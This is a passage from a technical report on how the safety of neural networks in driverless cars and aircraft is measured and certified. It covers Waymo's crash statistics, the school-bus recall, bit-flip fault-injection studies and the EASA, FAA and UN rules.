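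Neither tool requires information about the network's internal structure, so both could work on networks too large for formal proofs. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of the exact figures and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

However, an estimate within 1% isn't precise enough for a target of one in a billion. The very small probabilities come from the fitted curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that real scores don't always follow it. gRoMA's margin-of-error formula requires about 18,000 inputs for a margin of one percentage point, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion. A failure probability per image also has to be converted to an hourly rate. At 108,000 images an hour, a network that failed independently on one image in a billion would fail about once every 9,300 hours.

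The International Electrotechnical Commission highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level of IEC 61508, its general standard for industrial safety systems. But it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance.

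| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The crash counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are back-calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

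Waymo based the human figures on police records and traffic data from the areas where it operates. It left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the any-injury figure, it added an estimate of the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Some of these happen when a human driver hits a Waymo car from behind, which better software can't always prevent.

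Waymo's own staff produced these figures, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and released the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern safety equipment. Such equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

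### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published its own study in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the regulator, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

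They counted 64 such Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The two studies calculated different injury crash rates for human drivers, 3.77 per million miles in Waymo's study and 1.49 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo added unreported human crashes and gave more weight to busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues instead removed Waymo's trivial incidents. Both methods showed a reduction of just over 80%, which is a reason to trust the result. Comparing Waymo's crash rate from one study with the human rate from the other would be misleading.

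The overall figure combines cities with different results. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was 3% higher, but this was based on two crashes. The study also found no clear reduction in crashes with cyclists, because Waymo had only three such crashes.

Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Their human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful driver would be a harder standard to beat. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

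The results also apply only to the places where Waymo drives. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get little snow and that it has too few motorway miles to include. A network with an excellent record in Phoenix could still be dangerous in a Minnesota winter.

### What the record shows about deaths

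Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how many fatal crashes to expect. Human drivers in the studied areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is about twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash and leaves out motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile.

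At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's method counts such crashes even when its car was standing still. If Waymo had had no fatal crashes, that would be strong evidence that its rate was lower, because a fleet with the human rate would have only a 0.25% chance of having none over that distance.

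Waymo's cars have been in three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so between one and three crashes were fatal, unless police reports are missing. If their fatal crash rate were the same as human drivers', there would be a 1.7% chance of at most one fatal crash and a 15% chance of at most three. Waymo's rate is probably lower than the human rate, but the record is too short to show how much lower.

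The record is also far too short to show that aviation's target has been met. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even with no deaths, that would support an upper limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the 10⁻⁹ that aviation allows for one catastrophic failure condition.

### Why other fleets are hard to compare

Other driverless companies publish little or no mileage. For 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues judged that 50 of Cruise's 141 reported crashes and 10 of Zoox's 53 were serious enough to warrant calling the police. Without mileage, these counts can't show which company was safer. Zoox may have had fewer crashes only because it drove less.

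*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it can include every company that reports crashes. This method can show that rear-end crashes make up a larger share of one fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not whether that fleet has more rear-end crashes per mile or just fewer crashes of other kinds.

Mileage from supervised systems such as Tesla's can't show how safe the network would be alone, because an attentive driver may prevent collisions that the network would not have avoided. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the US government require all companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation.

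### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software. Waymo combines the miles from every release because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It says recent miles make up most of the total. Between March and June 2026, its cars drove about 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about ten crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but only about one fatal crash. If a single release had driven all those miles, Waymo could check its serious injury rate but not its death rate, and the next release might be ready by then.

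An update can introduce a new fault even when it fixes an old one. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability. They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how this can happen. US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove past it while the arm was still out.

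Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved on. This error required both the old feature and the new prediction method.

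The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

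The fault caused no collisions, so it does not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. Anyone who judged the software only by injuries per mile would have missed that the cars were breaking a rule that protects children. An operating record therefore needs to include dangerous behaviour as well as crashes.

### Did the fix work?

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus too. The software had correctly stopped the car at first, so fixing the software's decision-making alone wouldn't have prevented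 this.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

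Waymo responded that it had improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and that opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

Even if most incidents came after the fix, the rate may have fallen. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix was almost a year. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 12 in the next eleven, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by nearly 80%. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. It also needs to know what caused the later incidents, since some may be unrelated to the original fault.

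### Why shared faults are different

Human drivers make many mistakes, but mostly independently of one another. If one driver misunderstands the school-bus rule, the driver in the next car may still stop. All 3,067 Waymo vehicles in the recall had the same fault at the same time.

Suppose each of 3,000 human drivers has a one in a thousand chance of causing a death in a given year. Together they would cause about three deaths a year, and rarely more than eight. Now suppose a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars has a one in a thousand chance each year of receiving an update that makes every car cause a death. The long-run average is also three deaths a year, but the fleet would cause none in almost every year and 3,000 in a rare year. In practice, the company would notice the deaths and stop the cars before the total reached 3,000, but we could still learn little about this kind of risk from several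 good years.

For shared faults, the number of updates can matter more than the number of miles. If a company has released 20 updates without a disastrous fault, and each carries the same risk, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of about 15% per update. Driving more miles with the same 20 updates helps expose faults they already contain, but it doesn't show how likely the 21st is to introduce a new one.

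Changes in the surroundings can also expose a shared fault. NHTSA describes two recalls from 2026. In one, Waymo's software could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on motorways and keep driving at speed. A storm or a new construction site could put many cars in the same danger on the same day.

A company can also repair a shared fault across its fleet. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in all the affected cars within 12 days of starting, and nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. For the flooding and construction faults, Waymo restricted where or when the cars could drive until a permanent fix was ready.

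Companies can also limit the damage by trying an update on a few cars first, though a short trial finds only common faults. If 100 cars each drive 1,000 miles in a week without a problem, the 3/T rule excludes only faults that appear more than about once in 33,000 miles. The 12 known school-bus citations came over about seven weeks. If 3,000 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week during that period, they received one citation per 1.75 million miles, and a one-week trial with 100 cars would have had about a 6% chance of producing one.

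## Whether hardware faults in driving networks lead to collisions

Making a network tolerate failed parts is worth doing only if hardware faults cause a significant share of the danger. Collision investigations alone can't show whether they do, because a flipped bit may disappear without a trace when the computer restarts. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately corrupt a system and watch what happens.

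### How a stored bit flips

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. A high-energy particle that strikes the chip can disturb the charge enough to turn a 0 into a 1. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) also describes how a particle can cause a brief pulse in a logic circuit, which a storage element further along records as a wrong value. Running a chip at very low voltage to save power makes bit flips more likely.

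Memory faults have causes besides radiation. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) analysed faults in two manufacturers' memory chips in large data centres. Only 39% of the faults in one manufacturer's chips, and 28% in the other's, were probably transient. The rest kept coming back or never went away. *Cerberus* (2026) attributes such lasting faults to wear and to smaller memory cells, which vary more in manufacture. If a network weight is stored in a worn cell, reloading the weight may help only until the cell fails again.

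Faults also cluster in a few machines. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) reports that 1% of the servers in one large study had 97.8% of the correctable memory errors. If car computers are similar, most cars would rarely have an error and a few would have many.

### What a flip does to a stored weight

A network recalculates its intermediate values for each image, so a flipped bit in one of them usually affects a single image. The computer keeps the weights in memory and reuses them for every image. At 30 images a second, a flipped bit in a weight affects 1,800 images a minute until the computer reloads the network.

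The damage depends on which bit flips. The usual 32-bit format stores a sign, an 8-bit exponent E and a 23-bit fraction f, which together give the number

±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

A weight of 0.75 has f = 0.5 and E = 126, because 1.5 × 2⁻¹ = 0.75. Flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
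| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the second-highest exponent bit changes it from 1 to 0, which makes the weight almost zero. This is like removing one connection, which networks usually tolerate. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it from 0 to 1, which can make the weight large enough to swamp every other value in the calculation. In the fault-injection tests in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) likewise found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits were the most likely to change a network's answer.

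### What error-correcting memory catches

Error-correcting memory typically calculates eight check bits from every 64 bits of data. If one bit flips, the mismatch between the data and the check bits gives its position, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the memory can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips can look like one, so the memory may flip a bit that was right and pass on wrong data without a warning.

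Because a double bit flip is detected, though not corrected, the computer can reload the affected weight from permanent storage or hand over to a backup.

Beigi and colleagues measured 72 faults per billion hours per chip for one manufacturer and 96 for the other. About 23% of the faults affected more than one bit. With standard error correction, 17 of the 72 and 23 of the 96 would still cause uncorrectable errors. With Chipkill, a stronger scheme that can rebuild the data from an entire failed chip, none of the faults would.

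Some low-power memory has a simpler error-correcting code built into the chip. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) describes one that corrects a single flipped bit in every 128 bits. When several bits flip together, this code sometimes adds another wrong bit.

### Early fault-injection experiments

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) was the first large study of errors in accelerators, chips built specifically to run neural networks. The researchers flipped bits in simulated hardware running four image-recognition networks. In one case, a single flip made a network label a truck as a bird.

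About 70% of bit flips in the accelerator's main buffer changed the smallest network's answer, compared with less than 0.2% for the other three networks. This gave estimated failure rates of 87 per billion hours for the smallest network and at most 0.2 for the others. At its strictest level, ISO 26262 allows 10 failures per billion hours for the whole chip. Buffers were usually far more vulnerable than arithmetic circuits because they are larger and one stored value is used in many calculations.

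Training also affects how likely faults are to be critical. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) tested the same small network after training it separately on two sets of images. Critical faults were more than ten times as likely in the version that was 71% accurate as in the one that was 99% accurate.

In later measurements collected in a 2025 review by Li and colleagues, between about 0.1% and 1.6% of faults changed a network's output. The share was 0.12% for a DAVE-type steering network. But when Chen and colleagues tested activation limits, they found that about 20% of faults in a version of NVIDIA's steering network were harmful without those limits. The difference is probably due to where the researchers injected the faults and how large a steering change they counted.

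A wrong output also doesn't have to cause a collision. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two complete driving systems in simulation, one each from NVIDIA and Baidu. In 5,000 random experiments, no fault created a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. About 1.9% of the single-bit faults silently changed a driving command, and 7.35% made the software stop or freeze.

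Jha and colleagues give three reasons why the wrong commands did no harm. The system soon replaced them with commands based on new sensor data, other software smoothed out sudden changes, and most driving situations leave some room for error. In one test, the throttle command was wrong for 30 consecutive images, and the car compensated by braking.

They then used a statistical model of the car to search for dangerous combinations of fault and timing. The search found 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards when tested. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 simulated scenes. In one scene, another car cut in and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, just before a fault tripled the throttle command.

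These guided faults changed whole commands or other software outputs, so they don't show how often a real bit flip would have the same effect. The study also assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, so it didn't test lasting faults in the weights.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Researchers later corrupted the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source level 2 driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models. Its network uses camera images to predict the road layout, the car ahead and a path to follow. Ordinary software then turns these predictions into steering and speed commands.

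Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenPilot in a closed-loop simulator for *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. In the four scenarios, the car followed a bend, slowed for a junction, stopped for an obstacle or had another vehicle cut in front of it.

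The researchers tried to produce five kinds of mistake: accelerating, steering left, steering right, and accelerating while steering to either side. They ran each combination of scenario and mistake 20 times, for a total of 400 runs. Each fault flipped two bits in the stored weights.

The researchers used an automated search to find the bit flips that pushed the predicted path furthest in the direction they intended. Another program monitored the simulated traffic and triggered the flips when the resulting error would be most dangerous, for example when the gap to the car ahead was small. For comparison, the researchers also used random flips and random times.

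| Flips | Timing | Runs with a forward collision | Runs with a side collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous moment | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen | Dangerous moment | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. One reason is that a flipped weight stays wrong, so a fault that occurs at a safe moment may still be present when the situation becomes dangerous. Another is that the "random" times fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and closing on the vehicle ahead.

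When the chosen bit flips affected only the steering, collisions occurred after about three seconds on average, which would leave a driver little time to react. In a smaller test on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network, flips chosen to cause acceleration led to forward collisions in 27.5% of runs.

No collisions occurred in the runs with random flips, but if there were 400 such runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.75% by the 3/T rule. The random faults also changed only sign bits, and flipping a sign bit does much less damage than flipping a high exponent bit.

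An earlier study of the same network, *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, gives a better estimate of the average. It injected 1,000 random double flips and recorded no forward collisions and a side collision rate of 0.1%. But OpenPilot's safety checks handed control to the driver in 21.4% of the runs, which isn't possible in a driverless car. Learning by Cheating, a fully autonomous research system that had no such checks, collided in 5.9% of runs with random double flips and in none without them.

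The random results support the view that hardware faults are a minor problem, but the chosen flips show that two wrong bits are enough to make a working system steer into another vehicle. These results are compatible because the random tests estimate the average risk, while the search looks for the worst case. Schmedding and colleagues count about 5.8 billion possible double flips in OpenPilot's network, so chance is very unlikely to produce any particular one. The risk from accidental faults depends on how many of these flips are dangerous, which the search doesn't count. The worst case matters more for a deliberate attack, because the attacker may be able to choose the bits.

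### Estimating the collision rate

Three quantities determine how often accidental flips in the weights cause collisions:

collisions per hour = uncorrected flips per hour × share of flips that are critical × share of time in a vulnerable state

As a rough estimate from published data, a car's computer with 32 gigabytes of memory on eight chips would have 160 uncorrectable memory faults per billion hours. This assumes 20 per chip, midway between the two figures from Beigi and colleagues. Only faults in the part of memory that holds the network's weights count here, so the relevant rate depends on the size of the network.

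The collision rates from random double flips are the best available figures for the critical share. Jha and colleagues' 68 scenes out of 7,200 suggest that the share of time in a vulnerable state is about 1% for a fault that lasts one image. But a flipped weight can persist until a vulnerable moment arrives, so a cautious estimate uses 100%.

| | OpenPilot's network | Learning by Cheating | Model with 7 billion parameters |
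|---|---|---|---|
| Memory used by the weights | 23 MB | 85 MB | 14 GB |
| Uncorrected faults in the weights, per billion hours | 0.12 | 0.43 | 70 |
| Critical share | 0.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% (assumed) |
| Collisions per billion hours | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 4 |

Even the highest figure is far below the rate of injury collisions in Waymo's record, which is about 17,000 per billion hours if the cars average 25 miles per hour. But the estimate of 4 for the largest model would be 40% of ISO 26262's strictest limit of 10.

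The estimate also assumes that the car keeps driving after its memory reports an uncorrectable error. A car that responded correctly would have far fewer of these collisions.

The fault rates come from data-centre memory, which doesn't have to withstand a car's heat and vibration, so they may not apply to cars. Nobody has published a critical share for the networks in today's driverless cars. Real faults may also differ from the double flips in these tests, since a single memory fault can damage many weights at once.

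### Chips that silently give wrong answers

Memory faults may not be the largest hardware risk, because some processors have manufacturing defects that make them give wrong results without warning. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres do this. The typical defective chip produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 1,200 hours.

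Averaged over all chips, the rate is about 820 wrong outputs per billion hours. To estimate collisions from this rate, engineers would need to know how often a wrong output from a driving computer is dangerous. In Jha and colleagues' processor tests on NVIDIA's system, about 46 faults changed a driving command and none caused a hazard. By the 3/T rule, up to about 6.5% of such errors could still be hazardous, which would mean up to about 50 hazards per billion hours.

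This is an upper bound, not a prediction, but the evidence can't rule out a rate several times higher than ISO's strictest limit. Even that rate would be less than 1% of the rate of injury collisions in Waymo's record. The comparison also assumes that car chips have as many defects as Google's and that their errors resemble random faults. Mitra and colleagues found that defective chips repeat their errors, so one bad chip could repeatedly endanger the same car.

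These defects are hard to find. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines. Chip makers couldn't reproduce the problem in 36% of the chips that Google returned for analysis. A car maker investigating an unexplained swerve could have the same difficulty.

Defective chips also produce more complicated errors than most researchers inject. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in a data-centre graphics processor. Fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip events changed only one bit, so tests that flip one bit at a time may give misleading results.

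### What has caused collisions so far

The best-documented failures of automated driving were not caused by hardware faults. Cruise's car misjudged a collision before it dragged a pedestrian, and a software release made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. Jha and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla collision in which the car recognised a vehicle ahead too late. Investigators attributed this to the design of the perception system.

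Schmedding and colleagues write that transient faults have already contributed to vehicle collisions, citing a 2013 article about a Toyota. That case concerned conventional throttle software rather than a driving network. The lack of confirmed collisions caused by hardware faults in driving networks is only weak evidence that such faults are harmless, because investigators could easily mistake a hardware fault for a software bug.

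A hardware fault and a misjudgement can have the same effect on the road. A flipped bit can make a network miss a vehicle, but so can low sun, which is far more common. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) fed false information to simulated cars crossing a junction, without specifying its cause. In 18,356 simulations, missed vehicles, phantom objects and delayed information all significantly raised the odds of a collision.

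### Protection and its cost

Car computers protect much of their memory from errors. In their tests of the NVIDIA and Baidu systems, Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes covered the main memory and the processors' fast internal memory. These codes don't protect the circuits that do the arithmetic. For the most critical control tasks, car makers commonly use processors with two cores that run the same program in step and compare results. NVIDIA designed its driving software for a computer with two main processors and two separate graphics processors. Having several chips adds safety only if one can take over from another.

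Public cost figures are scarce. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, report that error correction, duplication or triplication adds between 12% and 125% to a chip's area, cost and power use. In their example, full error correction raised the cost of a robot's motion-planning chip from $59.90 to $70.00. Protecting only the most critical data raised it to $63.60 and still met the second-strictest level of an industrial safety standard. Ten dollars adds little to the cost of a car, but duplicating a large graphics processor costs much more and uses more power.

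Designers can also strengthen individual circuits. According to Li and colleagues in 2017, one type of hardened storage circuit takes 15% more space and cuts the failure rate about sixfold, while tripling the circuit takes 3.5 times the space and cuts the rate a millionfold. Designers could reduce failures a hundredfold with about 20% more circuit area by putting the strongest protection on the most sensitive bits.

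Protecting the network alone isn't enough to prevent failed drives. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests on real embedded computers connected to a driving simulator. Bit flips in the control software, which issues the final commands, caused the most failed drives, while flips in the perception network caused the fewest. In separate tests, PilotNet failed to complete about 10% of lane-following drives when one in ten camera images was missing.

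Flipped weights are easier to correct, because the weights of a finished network don't change while the car is driving. The computer can regularly calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if the data does, and reload the network if it is wrong. A computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could read OpenPilot's weights in about a quarter of a millisecond. The chosen steering flips took three seconds to cause a collision, and checking once a second would usually catch a flipped weight sooner than that. A checksum wouldn't catch a defective processor that reads the right weights and calculates the wrong answer.

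## What aviation and road regulators accept as evidence

Aviation and road regulators both ask for a mix of the four kinds of evidence, but they allow networks to do different jobs. Aviation authorities have so far kept trained networks out of functions whose failure could kill people. The road rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 let a network do all the driving if its maker can show that the car is safe enough.

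### Why aviation needed a new process

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, depends on tracing code to written requirements, which nobody can do for a trained weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a network may behave slightly differently once developers move it from the powerful computers used for training to a small computer in the aircraft. In 2021, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States concluded that the existing methods were not enough on their own.

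EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left side running down from system requirements to code and the right side running back up through tests of the code and then of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

### The W-shaped process applied to collision avoidance

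The Stanford collision-avoidance network was a research prototype, but it shows what each step would involve. The developers would first define its operational design domain, mainly as ranges for the seven state variables, such as the slowest and fastest speeds of both aircraft. They would then write requirements for the network as a whole, such as how often its output may differ from the table's and how quickly it must produce an output.

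The choice of operating domain affects how safe the network looks. Many of the near collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the developers could exclude some of them by limiting the domain to aircraft flying at 200 feet per second or faster. They would then have to show what the system does when an aircraft slows below that speed.

In the next step, EASA wants the data to be complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the domain. The score table is unusually complete, because it covers every grid state and a computer calculated every score. But a correct copy of the table can still contain bad advice, as Jeannin and colleagues showed for a development version of the airliner table.

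EASA also expects developers to test the network on independent data. The Stanford researchers deliberately trained and tested on the same table, so an applicant would need separate test data. The applicant could choose points between the table's grid points and calculate their scores with a new run of dynamic programming.

During training, developers record how they produced each version of the network, from the raw data to the final weights. If an aircraft gives a strange advisory, investigators can use this record to look for the cause. For the Stanford network, the record would have to include the asymmetric loss.

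Applicants who want EASA to count the training process as evidence must also show that their training software works correctly. EASA prefers evidence about the finished network, whose weights stay fixed in service.

The developers then check the trained network against its requirements. They could compare the network's outputs with the table at all 120 million states, prove properties for the ranges between those states, and simulate encounters. EASA is exploring mathematical proof as evidence, but its guidance also accepts extensive testing. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how often the network will be wrong on inputs outside its training data.

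By a standard formula, estimating an error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million random test cases. A computer can generate and label that many aircraft encounters, but for a camera network, people would have to collect and label that many independent images. In both cases, the estimate applies to real use only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as real ones.

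A two-year research project on this step studied generalisation, robustness and whether the data represent real conditions (EASA 2024). EASA used the first findings to expand its guidance.

The last new step is to convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check it there. Suppose the computer stores scores in steps of 0.25 to save memory. Scores of −1.00 for a strong left turn and −1.10 for "clear of conflict" would both become −1.00, and the system could no longer rank one advisory above the other. EASA requires developers to document such conversions and show that they don't make the network worse. If the developers later change the computer, they have to work out which checks to repeat.

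In January 2024, EASA and Daedalean updated their joint report on neural networks with an appendix that examined whether graphics processors could meet aviation's hardware rules and identified several challenges.

After these steps, the developers return to the conventional process and test the whole system. EASA also expects engineers to understand the network well enough to justify its behaviour, and users to understand its advice. Where full insight into the network is impossible, EASA expects additional safety measures, which could include a safety net or a run-time monitor.

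### How critical a learned function can be

EASA will at first accept no learned components at software levels A and B. A wrong turn advisory could cause a mid-air collision, so a safety assessment would probably put the Stanford network at one of those two levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a network's level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

The joint committee's planned standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, has the same limit. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only networks trained on labelled examples before delivery, up to level C. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning, which developers of driving networks now use, until a second edition.

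In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Three supporting reports, including one on example uses, are due in June 2027.

The FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant and records the agreement in an "issue paper", rather than writing general guidance first. It plans to start with less critical functions and with networks that don't keep learning in service.

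One early case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude. Like the Stanford network, it replaces a method that needs much more computing. The company described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, and submitted test results. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could meet its rules.

The altitude network is at level D, which means its failure would only slightly reduce the safety margin, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Level D appears to be the highest level at which a regulator has publicly accepted a way for a neural network to comply. Approving an issue paper settles what evidence the applicant must provide, which is a narrower step than certifying an aircraft that uses the network.

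The FAA also has doubts about the joint standard, because it focuses more on how developers work than on the network they deliver. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished network, such as expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For the Stanford network, one such requirement might be that a 10-foot change in distance never changes a score by more than 0.05. Engineers could try to prove this with verification tools, so the FAA's approach may suit the second view better than a process standard does.

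EASA had expected to approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) lists the likely candidates, first a system that warns of a runway overrun and then one that detects other aircraft. EASA does not appear to have announced either approval by early December 2026.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted two texts that share a technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group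 that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides separately whether to put it into national law.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

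The rules cover cars at level 3 and above, which do all the driving within their operational design domain. At level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. The car must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk.

The rules don't specify a crash rate for this driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes the driver as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with a reference driver or with a set of expected behaviours, and the guidance doesn't recommend one method over the other.

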